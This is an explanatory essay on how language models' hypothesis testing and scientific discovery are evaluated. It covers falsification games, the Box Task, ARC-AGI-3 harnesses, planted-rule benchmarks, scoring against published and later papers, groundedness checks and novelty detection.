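In the second row, a player who tried only negative tests would never find the mistake. The player can't know which row they are in, but Klayman and Ha showed that they can still make a sensible choice if they know roughly how common the property is. Let p be the share of all cases that have it, and suppose the hypothesis picks out about the same number of cases. Then

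z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p) / p

where z⁺ is the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, and z⁻ is the chance that a negative test does.

For example, suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis picks out 100 people, of whom 50 are ill. The other 50 patients are among the 9,900 people the hypothesis calls healthy. Examining someone the hypothesis calls ill, which is a positive test, has a 50% chance of refuting it, while examining someone it calls healthy has about a 0.5% chance. Klayman and Ha argued that positive tests are also better for most real questions, because those questions concern something uncommon. The formula doesn't apply to "increasing by two", which covers far fewer triples than the true rule.

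Which cases to check also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An employer who mainly fears hiring an incompetent person should check the applicants who seem competent. A doctor trying to contain a dangerous infection should recheck people who tested negative, because a missed case could infect others.

Klayman and Ha also describe a 1980 experiment in which Tweney and colleagues changed only the feedback. They labeled increasing triples "DAX" and all others "MED" instead of answering yes or no. People used even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the problem much more often. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of both, which led them to triples they would otherwise have ignored.

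### Language models in the same position

The 2-4-6 task is probably in language models' training data, so a test needs new rules. *WILT* (2024) keeps the three-number format but varies the rule. The model can try up to 30 triples and must then write a program equivalent to the hidden rule. Contrived alternative rules, such as "increasing, unless the first number is 12", remain hard to rule out.

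*FALSIFYBENCH* replaces numbers with categories of things. In one game, the model sees "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" (a bat, a bird and a small primate) and has to discover that the hidden category is "animal". The researchers drew the three items from a narrower category, "vertebrate", so that the model's first guess would probably be too narrow. On each turn, the model states its current hypothesis and proposes three more items. A second copy of the model, which is given the category, replies "Conform" or "Do not conform". The first copy can announce a guess at any time and continue if the guess is wrong, for up to 20 turns.

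If the hidden rule is "animals" and the model's current hypothesis is "vertebrates", the model can refute the hypothesis by proposing an ant, a snail and a jellyfish, which fit the rule although the hypothesis predicts that they won't. Proposing a dog, a frog and a trout can't refute it because they fit both the rule and the hypothesis, and neither can a hammer, a spoon and a chair, which fit neither.

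The researchers tested 12 models on 100 games. These are some of the results.

| Model | Games solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68% |
| GLM-5 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 12% |

Among the models that ran without long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, and the others solved 33% to 35%. The two weakest models in the table reason at length but are small. Positive tests made up 66% to 82% of the tests run by models without long reasoning, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat.

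Models that used more positive tests solved fewer games (the rank correlation was −0.78). The pattern also held in an analysis that allowed for general differences between models. In that analysis, the estimated odds of success for a player using only positive tests were about one-sixtieth of those for a player using only negative tests. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't make any model change its strategy. The games also favour negative tests by design, so the result doesn't mean that scientists should always prefer them.

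Wrong feedback could have been another explanation, since the second copy of the model sometimes misjudged what belonged to a category. A person checked one test and one guess from each game, and most models' feedback was right 85% to 95% of the time. Errors in the checked turns had no clear effect on success.

Refuting a hypothesis helps only if the next one is better. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its current hypothesis on 59% of its turns, more often than any other model, but GPT-5.2-Chat solved more games with a refutation rate of 49.5%. In a simple successful game, a player might move from "vertebrates" to "animals". In failed games, players more often proposed categories that only partly overlapped with the right one, or hypotheses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". At least one hypothesis about spelling or similar features appeared in 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games.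 Some of these hypotheses could be an effect of failure rather than a cause, since a game that lasts all 20 turns gives the player more chances to propose them.

### The Box Task

In FALSIFYBENCH, a player must name the category to win. In tasks without this requirement, a player can succeed without finding the rule, and a children's puzzle shows how often this can happen. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 100 children aged 7 to 10, who had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. Each key had a coloured tag with either a number or a shape on it. A teacher in a video first misled the children by telling them to match the colours and opening the red box with the red key. The true rule was to match the number on the key to the number of shapes on the box.

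| Box | Key of the same colour | Key with the same shape | Key that opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 1 moon | Red, number 1 | None | Red, number 1 |
| Pink, 2 clouds | Pink, number 6 | Grey, cloud | Grey, number 2 |
| White, 4 diamonds | White, number 7 | Orange, diamond | Orange, number 4 |
| Purple, 3 hearts | Purple, arrow | Green, heart | Green, number 3 |
| Blue, 5 triangles | Blue, star | Yellow, triangle | Yellow, number 5 |

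The children had to pick up a box to see how many shapes it had. The locks were also unreliable, and the right key failed at least once for half the children. Sixty-six children opened every box, but only 15 consistently chose the right key for new boxes afterwards. Another 30 matched by colour and 28 by shape.

To explain this behaviour, Qin and colleagues built a model that keeps a small set of weighted hypotheses, called particles. It tries the key and box with the highest expected information gain and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The model gives success a probability of ρ, its estimate of how reliable the keys are, if a hypothesis predicts that the key will work, and zero if it predicts that the key won't.

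Suppose the colour rule and the number rule each have a weight of 50%, and ρ is 0.8. The white key then fails to open the white box. This failure had a probability of 20% under the colour rule and 100% under the number rule, so the weights become 17% and 83%. A second failure with the same key reduces the colour rule's weight to about 4%. If ρ were 1, the first failure would eliminate the colour rule. When ρ is below 1, retrying a failed key can therefore be sensible, and the children often did so.

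When a few particles hold most of the weight, the model replaces those with little weight with new hypotheses. These can be arbitrary lists of which key opens which box, so the model can open every box without finding the number rule. It found the rule in about 20% of simulations, close to the 15% of children who did.

The model reproduced the children's progress less well when it assumed the keys were reliable or could not invent new hypotheses. On a measure of misfit where lower is better, the full model scored 46. It scored 100 when it assumed reliable keys, 109 when it could not invent hypotheses and 327 with both restrictions. The evidence for inventing hypotheses is stronger, because assuming reliable keys made no significant difference when the researchers predicted each child's next choice of key and box.

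In another version, a language model writes each hypothesis as a short Python program and revises programs that fit the evidence poorly. GPT-5.2 could finish the task with a single particle, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 needed about ten to finish consistently. DeepSeek never found the number rule, even when the prompt listed the number of shapes on every box. Some of its final programs accepted a key if either the shape or the number matched.

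In one run, GPT-5.2 tried the colour rule first and then matching shapes. After two failures it began picking up boxes, and it worked out the number rule after examining all five. The right key for the pink box then failed because of the simulated unreliability. GPT-5.2 kept the rule, tested it successfully on the red box and returned to the pink one, which opened.

The agents always tried the teacher's rule first, while 21 of the children did not. After a few failures, the agents also examined the boxes systematically, while 30 children examined none. An earlier version of the paper, *Hypothesis Generation and Inductive Inference in Children and Language Models*, concluded that the agents "over-observe and over-comply" relative to children. That comparison isn't quite fair, because picking up a box used some of a child's five minutes and might not have revealed every shape, while an agent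 had no time limit and always got the exact number. In the revised version, Qin and colleagues warn against treating the agents as a model of how children think.

### ARC-AGI-3

Unlike the Box Task, ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced on March 25, 2026, doesn't tell the player what the goal is. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player receives one or more grids of 64 × 64 coloured cells, its progress through the levels and a list of available actions, such as moving in a direction, clicking on a cell or undoing a move. It isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level. Later levels build on the same mechanics and add new ones, so a rule the player has learned stays useful but may need revising.

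The score depends on how many actions the player uses. A completed level earns 100% if the player matches the human baseline, up to 115% if it uses fewer actions, and less than 100% if it uses more (*VISTA*, 2026). An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. This scoring rewards players who learn a lot from each action, though it also rewards good planning once they know the rules.

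At launch, humans could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's own *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports that by November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. ARC Prize also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, presumably from an adapted setup.

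The setup, often called a harness, is the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness gives the model all the information needed to solve the game, but the model has to write notes on anything it needs to remember. The adapted harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two for an earlier version of Astra, from September 2026.

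| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at no reasoning effort with its earlier work preserved than at maximum effort with only its notes. The adapted setup, which preserves that work, does not suggest rules or experiments, so the model still does the induction. But to revise a hypothesis, a model needs to remember what it has tried and why it failed, and the adapted setup keeps much of that record for it. The standard score measures both induction and note-writing skill, and a low score may reflect forgetting more than an inability to find rules.

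This led to a dispute over an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% on the official setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same setup for every company. It now reports both kinds of score, which is sensible because the two measure different things.

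Other harnesses can also organise a model's planning or let it run code, as one called PRO-LONG does. In a maze game with guards, Astra used PRO-LONG to write programs that found routes, modelled the guards' patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. The computer then did much of the checking, but Astra had to work out what to check.

Astra's notes also give some evidence that it was using rules. It used a compact notation of its own to record where objects were and how they interacted, and wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to change the lengths of two mechanisms. With the adapted setup at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could solve the games.

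Some of the early human advantage may have come from vision. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text, and people were no longer more efficient than the models. The text versions were not exact equivalents, since some of the original puzzles are spatial. DiG-bench also compares play when the rules are given with play when they are not, which helps to separate finding a rule from using it.

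ARC-AGI-3 is now close to saturated, and its games are simpler than experiments because the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A model can therefore safely rule out a hypothesis after a single failure, which it can't do in the Box Task or in most laboratories.

### Discovering physical laws

In several newer tests, the hidden rule is an equation. *NewtonBench* has 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics, in which an agent chooses experiments on a simulated system and tries to recover the law that governs it. *PhysGym* (2025) has 97 problems from six areas. *SciGame* (2026) uses both real worlds and counterfactual ones, whose laws a model can't simply remember. In one setting, the agent gets no list of candidate laws and decides when it has run enough experiments.

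The choice of experiment matters here, as it does with triples of numbers. Suppose a force is 8/rⁿ, where r is the distance between two objects and n is unknown. Measuring the force at a distance of 1 gives 8 whatever n is, so repeating that measurement can't reveal n. At a distance of 2, the force is 4 if n is 1, 2 if n is 2, and 1 if n is 3.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) gives the agent a fixed number of rounds to run experiments on simulated moving particles. The agent can also propose a form for the law and have the software fit its constants to the data. In the example above, an agent that proposed 8/rⁿ could leave the software to find n, but it would still have to think of a power law and test more than one distance. At the end, the agent submits a program and a short explanation in words. The program is scored on how well it predicts new trajectories, and the explanation is scored on how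 well it agrees with a human-written rubric.

The two scores can differ because a wrong law may predict well. If the true force is 8/r² and the agent proposes 8/r^2.05, its predictions are off by at most 3.4% for distances between 1 and 2, and by about 21% at a distance of 100. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that NewtonBench instead mainly checks whether the proposed equation is equivalent to the hidden one. That check would reject 8/r^2.05 however well it predicted. Each of these checks relies on a simulator whose author knows the law.

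## Scoring scientific hypotheses against known or later results

Unlike the law programmed into a simulator, the answer to an open scientific question is unknown. To score a model's hypotheses without running an experiment for each one, researchers can plant a rule in the data, hide the conclusion of a published paper from the model, or wait to see what later papers report.

### Planting a rule in the data

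*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) uses 194 data sets, some real and some artificial. In one artificial task, the model reads about college applicants and has to propose what decides who gets in. The rule built into the data might be that the college admits students with an A in mathematics. In another task, the model reads invented social media posts and has to explain which party each writer will vote for.

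The score for the artificial tasks is the hypothesis discovery rate (HDR):

HDR = FDR × RC

The feature discovery rate (FDR) is the share of the true factors that the model's hypotheses mention. Relationship correctness (RC) measures, from 0 to 1, how accurately the hypotheses describe the effects of those factors. If admission depends on four factors and the model names three, FDR is 0.75. If the model gets one of the three effects right (1), another partly right (0.5) and the third wrong (0), RC is the average, 0.5, and HDR, the product of FDR and RC, is 0.375. GPT-4o did the scoring. On a sample of 100 pairs of hypotheses, its relationship scores were within one point of people's on a five-point scale 78% of the time, compared with 97% between two people.

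The researchers can make the tasks harder in five ways.

| What changes | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of factors | 1 to 20 | Grades, activities and family ties all matter |
| Depth | 1 to 4 | An A in mathematics counts only with a publication |
| Noise | 0 to 30% of outcomes | The college's decision is sometimes reversed at random |
| Distractors | 0 to 10 | The data include facts that make no difference |
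| Wording | Explicit or indirect | A voter's opinion is part of a longer post |

With one factor and no complications, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had the highest discovery rate of four models from 2024 and early 2025, at 93.8%. The models did almost as well when rules combined two factors, but the best rate with deeper combinations was 38.8%. Noise cut the Llama model's rate to 40.0%, and distractors cut it to 38.3%.

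Some of the planted rules were easy to guess without data. Given only a description of the admission task, every model scored above 50% at the easiest level. Liu and colleagues therefore made a second version in which the college admits students with an F in mathematics. Most models still found the simplest of these reversed rules, but the average discovery rate fell below 15% as the rules became more complex. The models had evidently relied on prior assumptions about colleges.

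OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, averaged 52% on 11 of the artificial data sets. It named 99% of the true factors, but its relationship correctness was only 0.52. Naming the factors was easier because o3 had to write 20 hypotheses for each data set and the discovery rate doesn't penalize wrong ones. On the deepest admission rule, o3 named every factor but scored 0.25 for their effects.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) penalises wrong hypotheses and gives credit for correct ones that are not on the researchers' list. It can do both because the evaluator keeps the program that generated the data. Suppose a model proposes that customers who haven't bought anything for more than 47 days are six percentage points more likely to leave. The evaluator sets the number of days to values on either side of 47 for simulated customers, lets the rest of the program run as before, and compares how many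 leave. A variable that is only correlated with the real cause fails this test. The claimed effect must also be within 10% of the measured one, so if the measured effect is 6 points, claims from 5.4 to 6.6 points pass.

The benchmark has 15 artificial worlds with 351 planted mechanisms, and each data set has between 1 and 10 million rows. The model is told which outcome to explain, but not which of the 53 to 65 variables matter or how many mechanisms there are. The best system, HypAgent, removes the effect of each hypothesis it accepts before looking for the next, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same strong effect. The evaluator confirmed 47% of HypAgent's hypotheses, and HypAgent found 51% of the planted mechanisms. For Claude Code, a general-purpose agent running on the same model, the figures were 31% and 39%. Like o3, HypAgent was better at identifying relevant variables than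 at working out how they affected the outcome. Of the 172 mechanisms it missed, it had identified a relevant variable in 119 cases but got the form or size of the effect wrong.

Artificial data are also tidier than real measurements. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, addressed this by adding known mechanisms to real data sets. They wrote equations for a mechanism from a published paper, such as molecules gradually blocking the surface of a catalyst. They then applied the equations to the measured conditions in an unrelated data set to calculate an outcome for each. The agent analysed the resulting data and explained them in ordinary words.

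To score the explanation, a second language model reads it without seeing the data, then predicts whether the outcome in each of a series of hidden cases would rise, fall or stay the same if one condition changed. The score is the share of predictions that match the equations. Two explanations worded differently can therefore get the same score, and a vague one scores badly because the second model can't tell from it what will happen. The table includes several comparisons the researchers ran to check the method.

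| Explanation given to the second model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Mismatched mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| None | 16.7% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, did best among the agents, but its explanations scored well below the true mechanism stated in words. On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's explanations were less useful than a mismatched one. Part of the gap is due to unfinished work. The agents had 30 minutes per task and, depending on the setup, gave no valid answer on 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks. The researchers scored these as if there were no explanation.

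On the easy tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6%, less than a simple calculation that looked at one condition at a time and needed no theory. The calculation had an advantage, because Xie and colleagues called a task easy if the calculation got seven to nine of ten predictions right. In a follow-up on 40 tasks, agents scored 10 points higher when they were given a summary of how the outcome varied with the conditions, so they had evidently overlooked patterns already in the data.

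When researchers plant a rule in a task, they can tell for certain whether a model has found it, but the result applies only to the artificial world they designed. Liu and colleagues warn against using results on their artificial tasks to predict success in real science. Xie and colleagues also replaced the scientific terms in their data with neutral labels so that agents could not recall the published mechanism, but this also removed the background knowledge that a chemist would use to choose between explanations.

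HypoBench includes seven tasks with real data for this reason, such as telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones and predicting which of two tweets people will share more. Nobody knows the true rules, so the score is how well a language model predicts new cases using the proposed hypotheses. On texts from new sources, hypotheses written from the task description alone gave an accuracy of about 63%. Hypotheses based on both data and published research gave 75% to 78%, about the same as a small model trained directly on the examples (77.3%). On texts from the original sources, the trained model scored 84.7% and the best hypotheses 76.0%, so the hypotheses had missed some patterns. Accurate prediction is also weaker evidence than a simulated intervention. One hypothesis, that tweets addressing the reader directly are shared more, could predict well even if direct address had no effect and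 was merely common among popular accounts.

Researchers can avoid both problems when someone has already measured every case, though few sciences have a table of such measurements. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) uses NAS-Bench-201, a public table of the measured accuracy of thousands of small neural networks. The model proposes rules such as "this change helps more when that component is present", and the researchers use the table to check whether each one is true. As the title indicates, selecting among the hypotheses raised the share of true ones beyond what a panel of language models expected.

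### Hiding the conclusion of a published paper

Real discoveries can serve as answers if the model doesn't know about them. The discovery of Neptune illustrates the procedure. A tester would tell the model that Uranus keeps departing from its predicted orbit, but hide what astronomers concluded from this. The model might then find a useful idea elsewhere, such as the fact that planets pull on one another, and combine it with the background to propose an eighth planet. The tester would compare this with the astronomers' proposal.

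In *ResearchBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues divide discovery into finding the inspiration, composing the hypothesis and ranking the candidates. They argue that a model that did all three perfectly would have solved discovery. This assumes that every discovery combines a known background with an idea that already exists somewhere. Even if that is not so, scoring the steps separately can show whether a model failed to find the right idea or failed to use it. MOOSE-Chem applies the same approach to chemistry. FIRE-Bench, which Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare with other tests in *Before the Action*, gives the model a research question and has it carry out the full study, in 30 cases.

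Contamination is the obvious danger, and using recent papers avoids it only until newer models are trained on them. Even if a model has never seen the paper, the answer key contains only the idea that one team happened to pursue and publish, so a different but equally good proposal would get no credit. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, give an example from research on how language models answer questions about long documents. They scored two proposals, one by GPT-5.2 and one by GLM-5, by their similarity to a published paper, and GLM-5's won. When they scored the same proposals against a different paper, GPT-5.2's won.

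Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the realism of published cases without treating the published idea as the only right answer. They collected 988 cases from research papers, accident investigations, financial analyses and similar documents. For each case, one AI agent reconstructed the facts available before anyone had reached a conclusion, and another checked that the text didn't reveal the conclusion. Experts examined 60 cases, and 92% passed every check. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses. A language model compared these and the hypotheses from the original documents in pairs, with their sources hidden.

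The published hypotheses came fourth, winning 58% of their comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked higher, each winning about 71%. The published hypotheses came sixth in biomedicine and machine learning, and ninth in social science. If these models' alternatives really were better, similarity to the published hypothesis would be a poor measure.

The ranking can't establish that they were. The judge rated each hypothesis on qualities such as fit with the facts and insight, without knowing which were true. The original hypotheses had evidence behind them, while nobody had tested the alternatives. The originals may also have been weakened when an AI agent extracted them from the finished documents and rewrote them. Scoring without an answer key avoids marking good alternatives wrong, but it makes the score depend on a judge's opinion.

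### Waiting for later papers

A model can't have been trained on papers that don't exist yet, so a tester can collect its hypotheses now and check in a year or two whether anyone has published something similar. Most researchers avoid the wait by giving the model only papers from before a certain date and comparing its output with later papers.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, scored hypotheses on 50 topics in machine learning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read papers from 2024 and 2025 in two-month batches and proposed about three hypotheses after each batch. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the hypotheses with papers published from 2025 onwards and rated each match from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more counted as a hit, which was supposed to require a similar problem, method and predicted result.

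The researchers compared three ways of organising the reading. CKM-Lite kept notes on each topic and updated them after every batch. CKM-Full also labelled what had changed, such as when new papers contradicted old ones. Batch put all the papers into one prompt. GPT-4o separately rated the hypotheses for several qualities, also from 1 to 10.

| | CKM-Lite | Batch | CKM-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses per topic | 17.3 | 13.7 | 17.8 |
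| Hit rate | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Topics with at least one hit | 36 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Originality | 4.20 | 4.77 | 5.64 |
| Precision about the gap in the literature | 6.21 | 6.75 | 6.59 |
| Falsifiability | 7.86 | 7.71 | 7.84 |

Even the best method's hypotheses missed about 94% of the time. A hit means only that a later paper pursued a similar idea, and that paper could have reported that the idea failed. A hypothesis that missed could still be true, because nobody may have tried the idea yet.

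One of the hits concerned RLHF, a way of training language models on people's preferences. The hypothesis was that a new framework combining "adaptive entropy regularization", another kind of regularization and "uncertainty-aware policy optimization" would be more stable than standard methods. A paper that appeared fifteen months later used entropy-aware control to make the same kind of training more stable. The two are similar, but the hypothesis leaves out how the parts fit together and how much more stable the result would be, so many different papers could have matched it.

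Vagueness raises the chance of a hit considerably. If a hypothesis has a probability p of matching any one later paper, and the judge compares it with n papers, then

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

assuming that the matches are independent. Suppose there are 100 later papers. A specific hypothesis with a 0.1% chance of matching each one gets a hit about 10% of the time. A vague hypothesis with a 1% chance gets one about 63% of the time. In the number game, a hypothesis that covered more numbers paid for it with a lower likelihood. A hit rate has no such correction, so a broad hypothesis gains from everything it covers and loses nothing.

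The results fit this concern, although three methods are too few to prove it. CKM-Lite had the most hits and the lowest ratings for originality and precision, while CKM-Full had the highest rating for originality and the fewest hits. Within CKM-Full, 3.8% of hypotheses prompted by several papers reaching similar conclusions were hits, compared with 0.8% of those prompted by a contradiction. Scoring by hits therefore seems to favor the next step that a field was about to take anyway. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that using such a system uncritically could draw more researchers into already crowded areas.

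Simulating the wait for later papers also reintroduces some contamination. Hypotheses preceded their matching papers by an average of 404 days, counting from the date of the papers in the prompt. The researchers date one matching hypothesis to March 2024, ten months before the paper it matched. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did not exist then, and its training data included later text. It could have learned where the field was heading from 2024 papers that were not in the prompt, so the true lead was probably shorter. Avoiding this problem would require recording hypotheses before the later papers appear.

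### True relations and supported reasoning

A narrower question leaves less room for vague answers. In *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Xiong, Xie and colleagues gave language models pairs such as a chemical and a gene and asked how the two were related. For most pairs, the possible answers were a positive relation, a negative relation or none. The correct answers came from a database of relations extracted from biomedical papers. The models could consult relations and papers from before 2023. The test used relations that more than one paper had reported and that first appeared in 2024 or later, after all the models' training data ended.

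The test has 2,024 questions. As a baseline, always choosing the most common answer for each kind of pair would get 41% right.

| Model | From memory | With database and papers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.8% | 67.0% |

GPT-4o did much better than chance on relations first published after its training ended, so it had learned something that extended beyond the known facts. The smallest model barely beat the fixed guess, and the extra material made it worse. These models are now old, and newer ones may have been trained on the answers.

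The score has a smaller version of the problem with published ideas. "No relation" means only that the database contains none, so a model that correctly predicted a relation found by a later study would be marked wrong. The test also measures only part of what a scientist does, because the researchers chose the pairs and the model didn't have to decide which genes were worth investigating.

Even a correct answer may rest on invented facts, because language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible statements with no basis in their sources. Xiong and colleagues built a checker called KnowHD that breaks a model's reasoning into single claims, looks up relevant papers and database entries for each, and uses a language model to judge whether these sources support the claim. The groundedness score is the share of claims that are supported. If a model gives five reasons for its hypothesis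 and the checker finds support for four, the score is 80%.

Better-supported hypotheses were more often right. On questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 61% overall and 73% when groundedness exceeded 80%. The researchers then had it write five hypotheses for each question and kept the one with the highest groundedness score. When the model had access to the database and papers, this raised its accuracy on all the questions from 59.9% to 63.4%, while taking the majority answer raised it to 60.5%. Without that access, taking the majority answer was more accurate than choosing by groundedness (61.9% against 59.8%).

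The evidence is weaker for hypotheses in free text. Two experts looked at 54 pairs, each with one well-supported and one poorly supported hypothesis, and judged the well-supported one more likely to be true about 59% of the time. That is equivalent to 32 of the 54 pairs, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in nine. The paper reports a statistically significant result (p = 0.027), but this figure matches a calculation that uses 108 independent judgments instead of 54 pairs. No one had tested the hypotheses either, so the experts were estimating which ones were true.

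Groundedness is a sensible way to check the facts behind a hypothesis, but a poor measure of the hypothesis itself. A new hypothesis goes beyond what the literature supports, and a groundedness check can't distinguish a bold hypothesis from a baseless one. Keeping only the best-supported hypotheses would tend to favor the most familiar ones.

### What result would refute the hypothesis

All these methods depend on knowing, or guessing, which hypotheses are right, but testability can be assessed before anyone knows whether a hypothesis is right. Wang and colleagues built Lit2Test, a benchmark in which a model reads summaries of four related papers and fills in six fields. In the example about long documents, one paper credited a reasoning step with reducing made-up facts, while another found that retrieving more text was enough. A good answer might look like this (the wording is illustrative):

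| Field | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Gap in the literature | It is unclear whether the reasoning step helps beyond retrieving more text |
| Hypothesis | With equal amounts of text, the reasoning step reduces unsupported claims |
| Smallest useful test | Run a model with and without the step on the same public questions |
| Deciding measurement | The share of claims that the text doesn't support |
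| Supporting result | The share is clearly lower with the step |
| Refuting result | The share is the same or higher with the step |

There is no answer key, so a model can propose any test that makes sense. Four models each wrote proposals for 200 sets of papers on machine learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the proposals in pairs, judging each pair twice with the proposals in reverse order the second time. It chose the same winner both times for 950 of the 1,200 pairs, and the researchers left the other 250 out of the main ranking. GPT-5.2 ranked first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge from another company produced the same ranking.

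The refuting result had little influence on this ranking. In a separate check, the judge scored each proposal on five qualities. The two proposals differed in falsifiability in only 33 of 180 judgments, and in falsifiability alone in only one. They differed more in whether the test was small enough to carry out and whether the measurement would settle the question.

This could have meant that the judge ignored the refuting-result field, so the researchers damaged only that field in 20 proposals. When the damage was obvious, the judge preferred the undamaged version in all 40 comparisons. With subtle damage, it preferred the undamaged version in a little over half and called most of the others ties. It called every comparison a tie when the researchers only reworded the field. The judge could evidently recognise a clearly bad refuting result, but the models seldom wrote one.

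In a small human check, three computer science undergraduates compared 90 pairs and often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 39 pairs where the students had a clear majority and the judge had been consistent, the majority agreed with the judge 34 times.

Tao and colleagues also found little variation in falsifiability. All three of their methods scored between 7.7 and 7.9 out of 10, although their hit rates differed by a factor of four. The researchers attribute this to the prompt, which required every hypothesis to name a setting, a method to compare with, an expected result and a plan for evaluating it. A rating based on these items will be high whenever the model includes them.

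Their RLHF example shows that completing the form doesn't guarantee a clear test. The expected results are smoother training, fewer repetitive outputs, better scores on mathematics and code, and more diverse answers, but there is no rule for what to conclude if only some of these improve. The field for how the idea might fail mentions only that the combined methods could be difficult to tune, which would give supporters of the idea a reason to keep trying after a bad result. Lit2Test is stricter because it requires one deciding measurement and an explicit refuting result, but nobody has run the proposed experiments, so it is unknown how many would be decisive.

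## Judging whether a hypothesis is new and promising

A testable hypothesis can still be of no use to a scientist if somebody has already tested it or it is very unlikely to be true. A reader can often tell from the hypothesis alone whether an experiment could refute it. But to judge whether it is new, the reader has to know what everybody else has proposed, and its promise depends on results that don't exist yet.

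### Why novelty is hard to establish

"Nobody has proposed this before" is a general claim about all earlier work. A single earlier paper refutes it, while a search that finds nothing supports it without proving it. The support is stronger when the search is more likely to find existing work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an idea already exists. If a search that would find an existing version 80% of the time finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to 17%. If the search would find one only 30% of the time, the chance is still 41%.

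Searches often miss an existing idea because its author used different words, particularly if the author works in another field. They also miss unpublished work, such as failed experiments and ongoing projects. Adams and Leverrier each predicted Neptune without knowing about the other's work. Claude agents' 2026 report of an enzyme family has led to a dispute over who discovered it first.

Novelty also comes in degrees. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* that even most papers people consider highly novel include some contributions that are not new. A proposal might apply a known method to a new problem, and a yes-or-no judgment of the whole proposal doesn't show which part is new.

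### Automatic checks

An AI scientist is a system that proposes research ideas and then carries them out. Most of these systems automatically check whether an idea is new. Typically, a language model writes search queries, reads the titles and abstracts of the papers they return, and decides whether any of them contains the same idea. The first version of a system called AI Scientist searches up to ten times and rejects the idea if the model still hasn't decided. Another system, CoI-Agent, searches up to three times and instead accepts the idea if it finds nothing.

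A quicker check counts shared words. One common measure divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across the two texts. The examples below compare two sentences with "An undiscovered planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus", leaving out "a", "an", "the" and "of".

| Sentence | Shared words | Different words in both | Overlap | Same idea? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distant unseen body explains the irregular motion of the seventh planet | 1 | 12 | 0.08 | Yes |
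| An undiscovered moon disturbs the orbit of Uranus | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | No |

A check with a threshold of 0.25 would accept the copy and reject the new idea. The AutoResearchClaw system uses this kind of check. Liu and colleagues tested it on published papers that a language model had rewritten as proposals. It caught 90 of the 100 that the model had changed only lightly ("we will" instead of "we did"), but none of the 300 versions that the model had reworded more thoroughly.

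Embeddings are better for matching ideas that have been reworded. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But two texts can also get similar lists because they share a topic, even if they propose different ideas. In the same tests, a threshold on embedding similarity separated copies from new ideas less well than a threshold on a standard keyword-search score.

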